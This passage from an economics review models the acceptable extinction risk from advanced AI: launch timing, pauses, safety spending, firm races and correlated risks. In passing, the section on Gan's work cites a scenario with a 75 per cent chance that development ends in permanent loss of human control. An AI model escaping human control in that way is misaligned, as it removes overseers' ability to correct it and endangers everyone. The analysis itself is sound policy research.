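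With γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner accepts a hazard of almost 9 per cent a year, at which humanity would survive for about 11 years on average. Growiec and Prettner report that the same planner accepts no added hazard at a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, because safe growth alone then has infinite value. But the AI path also has infinite value unless its hazard exceeds about 8.8 per cent a year, so at lower hazards the comparison is undefined.

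In another version, the hazard rises without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that in their preferred case, with γ = 1.5, the planner should "never" develop such an AI. This is too strong, because a perfectly safe AI would be better than none in their model, so an AI with a small enough hazard must be better too. By a rough calculation with their values, the planner could accept a hazard that starts at about 44 in a million a year. Their numerical method could not distinguish the corresponding parameter from zero.

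They also estimate the share of consumption that a planner with logarithmic utility would pay each year to remove a rising hazard with a ceiling of one in a million. With growth of 30 per cent, they report 78 per cent at a discount rate of 0.2 per cent and 1 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent. These figures appear to be for a ceiling ten times higher. For one in a million, their formula gives about 14 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so a planner with the lower discount rate would still pay more than a hundred times as much.

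All these results assume that a society without AI faces no risk of extinction, the kind of baseline that Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise. A constant background hazard adds to the discount rate, so a planner with a discount rate of 0.2 per cent and a background hazard of 0.8 per cent should use the row for 1 per cent. At γ = 1.5, this raises the highest acceptable risk from 1.6 to 22 in a million. The same hazard would make far less difference to a planner with a discount rate of 5 per cent.

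## Waiting, learning and choices that cannot be undone

A society that could adopt a technology later may do better to wait, even if the technology passes the break-even test.

Suppose a technology makes the future 25 per cent more valuable if it succeeds, so that G is 1.25 and the acceptable risk is 20 per cent. Its chance of causing extinction is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 28 per cent, and research will eventually reveal which. The average risk is 15 per cent, which is below the acceptable limit. If refusing the technology for ever is worth 1, adopting it now is worth 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.0625.

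A society that waits for the research will adopt the technology if the risk is 2 per cent, which is worth 0.98 × 1.25 = 1.225. If the risk is 28 per cent, adopting would be worth only 0.90, so the society will refuse and keep 1. The average of 1.225 and 1 is 1.1125. Until the answer arrives the society lives as it would have done anyway, so only the extra 0.1125 comes late. If the research takes L years, waiting is worth

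1 + 0.1125 × e^(−rL).

This is more than 1.0625 when L is below about 0.59/r. The rate r already includes the background hazard during the delay. The last column of the table shows how low the average risk must be before the society should adopt at once, if the two possible risks stay at 2 and 28 per cent and only the odds between them change.

| Effective discount rate (r) | Longest wait worth making | Highest average risk for adopting at once, if the answer takes 10 years |
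|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 118 years | 4.6% |
| 1% | 59 years | 6.6% |
| 3% | 20 years | 11.6% |
| 5% | 12 years | 14.2% |

If waiting were not an option, the discount rate would cancel out and the acceptable risk would be 20 per cent in every row. A patient society loses little by getting the improvement ten years late, so it should go ahead only if the risk is much lower.

Research is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If the two possible risks were 12 and 18 per cent, the average would still be 15, but the society would adopt the technology whatever the research found. Waiting would then only postpone the benefits.

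### Harm that cannot be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about the natural environment in 1974. People who leave a valley alone can still flood it later to build a dam, but they cannot get the valley back once they have flooded it. If people will later know more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits misses. Economists call this an option value. In the example above, an immediate answer would be worth 0.05, because half the time it would save the society from a gamble that loses 0.10.

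Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology that sectors of the economy can adopt one by one. The technology speeds up growth but may prove harmful, and society learns about the harm over time. They find that the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Jones attributes the delay in their model to irreversible costs.

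Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, because faster improvement then also increases the possible damage. Firms that bear only part of the damage will not adopt at the best pace on their own. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally does not fully correct the problem.

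The case for delay depends on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns as time passes. Gans (2024) considers harms that people can discover only by using the technology, such as whether AI will replace workers. If nobody uses it, nobody learns anything, so slowing adoption makes little sense. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, adds that this argument holds only if society can withdraw the technology or repair the damage afterwards.

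Extinction cannot meet that condition, because nobody would be left to use what the experiment taught. Gans's argument can still apply to weaker versions of a dangerous technology, if people survive the failures they cause and if those failures resemble the ones the full version might cause. It is hard to check in advance whether the failures would be similar.

### Waiting for the technology to become safer

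Research can reduce a danger as well as measure it. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this by Binder (2021), in which a society faces a background hazard until it launches a superintelligent system. The launch itself carries a transition risk, which safety research gradually lowers. Waiting makes the launch safer but prolongs exposure to the background hazard, so the society should launch when the two effects balance.

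If the transition risk is x and falls at a continuous rate s, one more year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch from 1 − x by about sx. As a proportion of that chance, the improvement is sx/(1 − x). Setting this equal to h gives the risk at which to launch:

x = h/(h + s).

If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and the transition risk falls by 10 per cent a year (s = 0.105), the society should wait until the transition risk is down to about 0.9 per cent. This takes 29 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent. A government that cares mainly about its own survival, and puts its chance of being destroyed at 1 per cent a year, would launch under the same rule once the transition risk fell to about 9 per cent.

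The rule counts only the chance of reaching a safe future and ignores the welfare that people enjoy before the launch. Adding that welfare connects it to the break-even formula. Waiting a year lowers the risk by sx, which is worth sx × V1. It also postpones the net gain from launching, (1 − x)V1 − V0, which costs r0 times that amount. The two are equal when

x = (1 − p*) × r0/(r0 + s).

So the chance to wait multiplies the acceptable risk by r0/(r0 + s), which is smallest when the society is patient and research is productive. The table shows the results for a technology with a gain ratio of 1.25 that does not change the hazard or population growth.

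| Effective discount rate (r0) | Launch risk if safety never improves | If risk falls 1% a year | If risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 20% | 15% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20% | 17% | 6.4% |

A 15 per cent risk passes the break-even test in every row. But if research lowers the risk by 10 per cent a year, even a society that discounts at 5 per cent should wait about eight years before taking it.

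### Bostrom's delay model

Bostrom's go/no-go model, which counts only people alive now, put the limit on launching superintelligence at a 97 per cent risk. His next model lets society choose the date. Yearly mortality is m0 before the launch (1 in 40) and m1 after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and the risk of a launch that kills everyone falls at the rate s. People should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

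(m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + s).

This is the formula from the last table with individual mortality in place of civilisation's hazard. An exponent in an intermediate line of Bostrom's Appendix B has the wrong sign, but the launch date he derives is correct.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent now and falls by 10 per cent a year. Without discounting, the formula gives a launch risk of 18.6 per cent, which takes 0.7 years to reach. At a time preference of 3 per cent it gives 15.1 per cent, which takes 2.6 years. The possibility of waiting has therefore cut the limit from 97 to 19 per cent for someone who does not discount. Bostrom reports these waiting times for other cases:

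| Yearly fall in risk | 20% initial risk, ρ = 0 | 20% initial risk, ρ = 3% | 80% initial risk, ρ = 0 | 80% initial risk, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 612 years |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
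| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast safety progress lead to an early launch. If progress is slow, waiting achieves little while people go on dying, and if it is fast, the work is soon finished. The longest waits come in between. (One figure in Bostrom's undiscounted table appears to be a misprint. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year he prints 14.3 years, where his formula gives 31.4.)

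The 612-year wait amounts to never launching for a planner who counts only people now alive, because they would almost certainly all be dead by then.

In a case where humanity as a whole should wait 29 years under Binder's rule, people alive now should launch after eight months. The whole difference comes from the danger during the wait, which is 2.5 per cent a year for an individual and 0.1 per cent for civilisation. In Bostrom's model, about half of the present population would die in those 29 years, but launching after eight months would expose all future generations to a risk about twenty times as high as Binder's rule allows.

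### When impatience hastens the launch

In these examples, a higher discount rate means a later launch, because discounting reduces the value of the distant years that success would add far more than it reduces the value of the years people would lose if an early launch went wrong.

The effect reverses if success also makes life sufficiently better from the start, because an impatient person does not want to wait for the improvement. Bostrom notes the reversal without giving a general threshold, but his formulas imply one. Discounting hastens the launch if the quality of life after success, divided by its present quality, is more than

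1 + (m0 − m1)/s.

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the threshold is 1.23, so making life 25 per cent better is just enough. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, life would have to become about 3.4 times as good. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and success would make life twice as good, someone who does not discount the future should wait about six months. With a time preference of 3 per cent, they should launch at once.

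Even an enormous improvement does not justify launching however high the risk. As the quality of life after success increases without limit, the launch risk approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + s), which is 34 per cent with a 3 per cent discount rate and 10 per cent safety progress. The limit stays below 100 per cent because waiting is worthwhile while the chance of success is still rising quickly. In the go/no-go model, by contrast, the acceptable risk approaches 100 per cent as the improvement grows.

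Bostrom also lets additional years count for less, using his curvature of 0.26. When life after success is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 per cent, this raises the recommended wait from zero to 1.1 years for a 20 per cent risk, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years for a 50 per cent risk. These changes are modest compared with the effects of safety progress or of counting future generations.

### Progress in stages

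Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom argues that before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can work only on weaker ones and have to guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the system, they can study it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. He therefore assumes moderate progress before the system exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and after that only slow fundamental research.

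Under these assumptions, the best plan usually includes a pause of a few months to a few years once the system is ready. If society can also control the pace of development, it is often best to speed up before pausing. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system that would normally be available in five years is launched after 1.3 years.

The advice to pause late follows fairly directly from the assumption that safety progress is fastest late. That assumption is plausible, but the size of the late speed-up is a guess. The advice to hurry before the pause is even less robust. It depends on the daily deaths that an earlier launch would prevent, so it is much weaker for a planner who also counts future generations. It also requires that people pause when they reach the late stage, and a race to get there may leave nobody able to stop.

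Bostrom considers what happens if the death rate changes during a pause. Systems just short of superintelligence might make wars or engineered diseases more likely, which would favour a shorter pause. Better medicine would favour a longer one. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years with the same risk of death that they now face in less than ten. He treats such a breakthrough mainly as a possibility for distant decades and does not estimate how likely it is. This is a weakness, because most of the urgency in his results comes from deaths that medicine might prevent without superintelligence.

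### Testing before a launch

Another model separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. The planner starts with no idea whether the risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the planner revises the estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or continue the safety work.

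By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 per cent. In an illustrative calculation from these assumptions, a pass then lowers the planner's estimate to 24 per cent and a failure raises it to 64 per cent. The planner launches early after a series of passes and delays for a long time after a series of failures. Compared with launching on the best date fixed in advance, testing sometimes shortens the wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. It raises expected welfare in every scenario, but only slightly, because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

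Such tests can identify a terrible system, but Bostrom acknowledges that they usually cannot tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Many break-even decisions depend on differences of that size. In the opening example, where the risk is 2 or 28 per cent, one such test would be worth 0.012, compared with 0.05 for a definite answer. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it would be worth waiting almost 20 years for the definite answer but less than six years for the test.

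A test also has no value if nobody will act on a failure. Bostrom's whole result depends on someone being willing to act, and this condition may be harder to meet than any technical requirement, since a developer who has spent years building a system has strong reasons to explain away a failed test.

### How a pause can fail

All these models assume that someone can choose the launch date. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Badly designed rules may add paperwork without reducing the danger. Work may move to less cautious countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while work on AI systems is paused, making progress abrupt and more dangerous when the pause ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require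 a dangerous concentration of power, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

A ban can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. This can happen even if everyone reasons consistently. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always gain from waiting a few more decades, and their successors will reason the same way.

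The risk that a pause becomes a permanent refusal weakens the case for waiting but does not settle the question. In the opening example, with a discount rate of 3 per cent and an answer due in ten years, waiting is worth 1.083 and adopting now is worth 1.0625. Waiting remains the better choice unless the chance of permanent refusal is more than 25 per cent. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, that threshold rises to 39 per cent.

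Bostrom thinks the risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. A leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions needs no new enforcement agency, and its pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he observes that leads are currently a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer but is also more likely to outlast its purpose. An international ban with strict inspection could prevent work from moving abroad, but if the ban turned out to be a mistake, the work could not continue anywhere. He suggests that rivals of similar strength might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

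### Pausing or paying for safety

The forum post that Bostrom credits to Houlden, which extends Jones's first model, also considers a pause before society switches on an AI that raises growth to 30 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most of the cases tested, the pause reduces welfare, because it postpones the growth. It helps only if utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 per cent.

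However, pausing gains about 3.3 per cent of the discounted value of the future in the best case, while the losses are around 0.4 per cent. The first calculations of the ideal pause length also contained a programming error, and the corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed. The extension is therefore weak evidence against pausing. It mainly shows that the value of a pause depends on how much safety work people do during it.

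In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that society will develop AI and asks instead how much to spend on reducing the risk. In the model, people alive now face a one-time risk of extinction in about ten years. They decide what share of their income to spend on safety until then, and give no weight to future generations.

A rough calculation shows why the answer is large. If a life is valued at $10 million, as in Jones's earlier work, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's national income per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

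The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, the ratio is 1.8 per cent.

In Jones's full model, the best amount to spend is usually higher. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that possible reduction. The best amount is then 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, it is 8.3 per cent. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best amount averages above 8 per cent of output, and in most cases it is at least 1 per cent.

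Under Jones's formulas, a decade of spending at the baseline 15.8 per cent lowers the risk only from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. The best amount is large because people value their lives highly, not because the spending is especially effective. If spending a whole year's output could achieve less than about 15 per cent of the possible reduction, the best amount would be zero.

The discount rate matters much less here than in the choice of when to launch. Raising it from 1 to 3 per cent a year, while keeping the same value of life, lowers the baseline figure only from 15.8 to about 14 per cent, because the danger is just ten years away. How effective the spending is matters far more, and nobody has measured that.

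### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The two promises are a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a deadline under which no stage of development arrives more than a year late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. A short delay is enough to keep the danger below the ceiling if safety research is productive, but years of delay may be needed if it is not.

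Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. Without any safety work, the danger from the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times to bring it down to that level. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the full reduction would take about 17 months.

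The 30-month deadline appears to leave time to spare if research is as productive as assumed. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive, even 30 months spent entirely on safety research would not be enough, and no rule can meet both the deadline and the safety requirement. Changing the order of the work or adding a pause at a different stage does not help.

Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research and then develops its systems at the original pace. Its computing power has grown fourfold in the meantime, so development needs only an eighth of that power instead of half, and the laboratory can use the rest for more safety work. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have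 received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

Both the 75 per cent risk and the productivity of research rest on untested judgments, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan sets productivity by assuming that a one-year pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, which already makes a pause very effective. The useful result is that the promised ceiling and the promised deadline can conflict. A regulator who cannot rule out unproductive research has to decide in advance which to give up.

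Safety research need not delay development if its computing power is diverted from serving customers. Gan (2026) estimates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. Over the development period, customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of normal use. Taking the computing power from development, and so slowing it, becomes the better option when much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, because such progress mainly needs time.

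### When others do not wait

Waiting can still be worthwhile even if someone else might go ahead. In the opening example, suppose a rival might adopt the technology immediately, exposing everyone to the same 15 per cent average risk and sharing the same benefits. A society that waits is no worse off if the rival goes ahead than if it had adopted the technology itself, and it gains from waiting if the rival does not.

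The calculation changes if the rival is more reckless. Suppose the rival's version carries a 25 per cent risk, the answer is due in ten years and the discount rate is 3 per cent. Waiting is then worse than adopting now if the chance that the rival goes first is more than about one in seven. So "someone else will do it anyway" is a reason to hurry only for a developer who is safer than the competition, and every developer has an interest in believing that they are safer.

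A further problem is that rivals do not share the benefits of development equally. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk rises with the gap.

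If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they hold back without government intervention, since neither wants to destroy its own future. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An agreement could be valuable in that range because it might move the firms from racing to restraint without forcing them to act against their own interests.

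A lower discount rate makes restraint easier to sustain, since a patient firm has more future profit to lose in a disaster. Faster safety progress also helps, because firms then need to hold back for less time. But even if safety knowledge advanced almost as fast as the firms could develop the technology, racing would remain stable when the danger was low enough. Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more tempting.

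The firms in this model hold back only to protect their profits and ignore losses to the rest of humanity. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would race less often if they took those losses into account. Firms that ignore them may therefore hold back only when the danger is far above what a society would accept.

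## Correlated risks

Two uncertain quantities are correlated if learning one would change what a person should expect of the other. The break-even comparison multiplies the chance of survival by the gain from success, and using the average of each is correct only if the two are uncorrelated. Correlations among the risks of several technologies, among the hazards of different years, and among the deaths of different people can also change p*. Calculations below without a named source are illustrative.

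### Large gains that come with large dangers

Suppose a new technology is equally likely to turn out powerful or weak. The powerful version triples yearly welfare but carries a 40 per cent risk of extinction. The weak version raises welfare by 10 per cent and carries no risk. The average gain ratio is 2.05 and the average chance of survival is 80 per cent, so multiplying the averages makes adopting worth 1.64 times as much as refusing. The true figure is

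0.5 × 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 × 1.1 = 1.45.

The averages overstate the value of adopting because extinction is most likely in the case where the society has the most to gain. In this example, the society should adopt anyway. But if the powerful version carried an 80 per cent risk of extinction, the averages would still give 1.23, while the true value would be 0.85 and adopting would be a mistake.

If the society used the overall average gain ratio in the formula, it would accept an average risk of up to 51 per cent. The true limit is 35 per cent, which corresponds to a 70 per cent risk from the powerful version. The formula should use the average gain ratio among the cases in which the society survives, which is 1.81 instead of 2.05 when the powerful version carries its original 40 per cent risk.

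Jones expects this correlation with AI. He calculates each acceptable risk for a known gain, so the correlation does not make any single figure wrong. It would cause an error if someone averaged his scenarios and compared the result with an average estimate of the danger.

The error is small when the technology only raises incomes and utility has a ceiling. Suppose γ = 2 and consumption would otherwise stay constant, but the powerful version makes it infinite and the weak one doubles it. The gain ratios are then 1.17 for the powerful version and 1.08 for the weak one. If the powerful version carries a 40 per cent risk, multiplying the averages overstates the value of adopting by less than 1 per cent. The correlation matters much more if the powerful version could also greatly lengthen lives.

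Larger gains can also come with lower risk. A machine that reliably does what its users intend may be both more useful and less dangerous than one that does not. If the weak version carried the 40 per cent risk and the powerful one were safe, adopting the technology would be worth 1.83, more than a calculation using the averages would give.

### Several technologies at once

Suppose a society can adopt up to ten technologies. Each has a 95 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe, and each adds 6 per cent of today's welfare. Each passes the break-even test on its own, since 0.95 × 1.06 is 1.007. If the risks are independent, however, the chance of surviving all ten is 60 per cent, and adopting them all has an expected value of 0.60 × 1.6 = 0.96, compared with 1 for adopting none.

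| Technologies adopted | Value if the risks are independent | Value if one common cause decides them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| 3 | 1.012 | 1.12 |
| 6 | just under 1 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.52 |

When the risks are independent, the society does best by developing three technologies. Developing the first puts a welfare of 1 at risk for a gain of 0.06, so its p* is 1/1.06, or 94.3 per cent. Each success increases the welfare at risk in the next gamble, which raises p*. Developing the fourth would put a welfare of 1.18 at risk for the same gain, so its p* is 1.18/1.24, or 95.2 per cent, just above the society's actual chance of surviving it.

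This result assumes that the technologies' gains add while their survival probabilities multiply. If each technology instead raised welfare by 6 per cent of the level the others had produced, all ten together would be worth 1.007¹⁰, or 1.07, and the society could judge each one separately. For technologies that raise incomes, even adding the gains overstates the benefit, because extra income improves welfare less when people are already richer.

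The ten risks might also have a common cause, such as a flaw in a component that all ten technologies use. Then either all ten are safe or all ten are fatal, so adopting them all is worth 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52. Once the society has adopted one technology, the other nine add no risk. Even if the common cause accounts for only half of each 5 per cent risk and the rest is independent, adopting all ten is still worth 1.20.

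Accurate separate assessments of the ten technologies might therefore not be enough for the society to decide whether to adopt three or ten. It would also need to know what could make several of them fail together.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, find a similar problem in choosing which disasters to prevent. In their model, consumption grows steadily except when a catastrophe permanently reduces it by a random fraction. Several types of catastrophe can occur, independently and more than once. Society can eliminate any type by permanently giving up a share τ of consumption, and w is the largest share people would be willing to give up to do so. Considered alone, a type of catastrophe is worth eliminating if w is larger than τ.

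When γ is above 1, they convert these shares into a benefit and a cost in terms of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1.

The best set of catastrophes to eliminate is the one that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

The benefits of preventing several catastrophes add, but the costs multiply because each payment comes out of consumption that earlier payments have already reduced. For m identical catastrophes, the expression is (1 + mB)/(1 + K)^m. The expression for the ten technologies, (1 + 0.06m) × 0.95^m, has the same form, with the risk of extinction in place of the cost of prevention.

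In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40 per cent of their consumption, now and at that date, to prevent either one. If prevention costs 35 per cent, preventing either one looks worthwhile. But after paying to prevent one, people would give up only a third of what they have left to prevent the other, which is less than it costs, so they do best to prevent only one.

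People would give up 40 per cent of their consumption to prevent the first catastrophe, but only a third if the second did not exist. The threat of a second loss makes preventing the first more valuable because a second loss would leave people poorer, and poorer people need what remains more. Growiec and Prettner argue that a background risk of extinction, by contrast, makes preventing a separate danger less valuable.

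Picking the best option first and then adding others can also give the wrong answer. One of Martin and Pindyck's examples applies directly to technologies. Suppose one technology would add 100 per cent of today's welfare at a one-in-three risk of extinction, and two others would each add 60 per cent at a one-in-five risk. The first is the best single choice, worth 1.33, compared with 1.28 for each of the others. A society that started with it would then add one of the others, reach 1.39 and stop. It would do better adopting only the two safer technologies, which together are worth 1.41.

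Martin and Pindyck also apply their rule to seven real dangers, assuming that the rate of time preference and the growth rate are both 2 per cent. With γ = 2, society should eliminate the risks of a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. This holds even though preventing the climate catastrophe costs 4 per cent of consumption and people would give up 4.8 per cent to prevent it. With γ = 4, society should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, because rare but very severe losses matter much more when γ is higher.

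They describe many of the inputs as speculative, and the choice of which dangers to avert changes so much with γ that the list is a poor guide to policy. None of the seven dangers would end civilisation. The better-supported conclusion is that a society facing several large risks cannot decide about each in isolation. Logarithmic utility is an exception in their model, because each catastrophe can then be evaluated separately.

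The model can also represent a policy that prevents two catastrophes at the cost of preventing one. If the measures against nuclear terrorism would also stop bioterrorism, bioterrorism would be worth preventing even with γ = 4, just as a common cause made the other nine technologies worth adopting.

### A hazard of unknown size

Risks in different years are correlated if they depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose the yearly hazard is constant but equally likely to be 0.01 or 1.99 per cent. Civilisation has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 500 years if the hazard is low and almost none if it is high, so its overall chance is 48 per cent. Using the average hazard of 1 per cent for every year would give a chance of only 0.7 per cent.

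The average hazard gives the wrong answer here because the hazard is either high every year or low every year, rather than varying independently from year to year. A world with the high hazard is unlikely to last, so people still alive after a century would have good reason to think that the hazard was low. The probability of the high hazard would have dropped from 50 to 12 per cent, and the average hazard from 1 to about 0.25 per cent a year. Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates uses the same mathematics.

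Uncertainty about the hazard leaves p* at 1/G if the technology does not change the hazard. It matters when the technology would nearly eliminate the hazard. Suppose success raises yearly welfare by a quarter and sets the hazard at 0.01 per cent, whatever it is now. With a constant population, the acceptable risks of immediate extinction are as follows.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Using the average hazard of 1% | Using both possible hazards |
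|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 58% |
| 0.5% | 73% | 52% |
| 3% | 40% | 36% |

With no time preference, using the average hazard greatly understates the value of refusing the technology. It implies that a society that refuses can expect to survive for 100 years, when the true figure is about 5,000. Almost all of those 5,000 years come from the possibility that the society is already safe without the technology. At a time preference of 3 per cent the error is small, because most of the missing years are so distant that discounting removes nearly all their value.

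Uncertainty about the hazard can also favour a technology that looks dangerous. Suppose the gain ratio is 1.25, the present hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, and the technology would replace it with one equally likely to be 0.01 or 1.99 per cent. If the technology is introduced successfully, the expected future is about 5,000 years, the average of 10,000 and about 50, compared with 1,000 years without it. A planner with no time preference should therefore accept up to an 84 per cent risk of immediate extinction to introduce it. If the planner instead used the average hazard of 1 per cent, the expected future would appear to be only 100 years, and the planner would refuse the technology even if its introduction were perfectly safe.

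That figure depends almost entirely on how low the lower hazard is. If it were 0.1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, the planner should refuse the technology. At a time preference of 0.5 per cent, the planner should refuse it even if the lower hazard is 0.01 per cent. A patient planner's decision can therefore depend on the difference between two very small hazards, and no new technology has a long enough record to distinguish them.

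### Everyone dying together

If there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, the expected number of deaths is about 820 million, the same as if a randomly chosen tenth of humanity were certain to die. Each person's chance of dying is also 10 per cent in both cases. But only the first case could leave humanity with no future.

In expected welfare, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population if the population would recover from those deaths. Suppose the population would otherwise stay constant, and that the shortfall after the deaths halves every 25 years. The chance of extinction is then about twice as bad at an effective discount rate of 3 per cent, and 29 times as bad at 0.1 per cent. If the population never recovered, the two would be equally bad.

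Jones acknowledges that his planner treats the two risks as equivalent because each person's danger is the same. His second model also implies this because its population grows at a fixed rate regardless of size, so losing a tenth of the people now means a tenth fewer in every later year. If the population instead returned to a limit set by land or food, even a planner who simply added up welfare would consider the chance of extinction worse.

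Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives an evolutionary reason for preferring independent risks. In an extreme version of one of his examples, winters are equally likely to be snowy or clear, white animals survive only snowy winters, and dark animals survive only clear ones. A type of animal that always turns white dies out in the first clear winter, and one that stays dark dies out in the first snowy one. A type whose members each turn white with a probability of one half loses half its members every winter but survives as a type. An individual animal has the same one-half chance of surviving the next winter in all three cases.

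Independent deaths average out in a large population, while collective losses compound from one generation to the next. Natural selection therefore favours the type with the highest average logarithm of expected offspring across the possible environments. Heller and Nehama describe this as linear utility for independent risks and logarithmic utility for collective ones.

This criterion cannot give a p* for extinction because, like the logarithm of population, it would rule out any risk of losing everyone. Explaining why animals evolved an aversion to collective risk also does not show that a society ought to share that aversion. However, the example shows why equal individual risks can lead to very different futures for the group.

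Under the total view, V0 already includes the welfare of future generations, so their loss is not in itself a reason for extra aversion to extinction. Justifying extra aversion requires a further loss, such as the end of every project that people hoped others would continue. The formula can represent this loss with a negative Vc.

Such aversion can lead a planner to lower everyone's chance of survival. If we ignore any later recovery of the population, a planner who regards extinction as twice as bad as the individual losses combined would let almost a fifth of humanity die for certain to avoid a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Each person's chance of dying would nearly double. People who cared only about their own survival would all object, though those who also cared about humanity's survival might agree.

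Grief can also be a reason to prefer collective risk. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. If they take separate aircraft, one of them will die and three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a one-in-four chance of all dying, but otherwise they all survive. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together. The American president and vice-president travel separately so that one of them will be able to govern. The certain death of a tenth of humanity would cause immense grief, but humanity's position is closer to that of the two leaders, since somebody has to survive for anything to continue.

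Fairness can also conflict with avoiding catastrophe. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of N with giving everyone an independent 1/N chance of dying. *Equity and Public Risk* explains that someone who wants risk shared equally would prefer the independent risks, while someone averse to catastrophe would prefer the certain death, because independent risks might kill several people at once. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney's proof that the two aims always conflict assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes.

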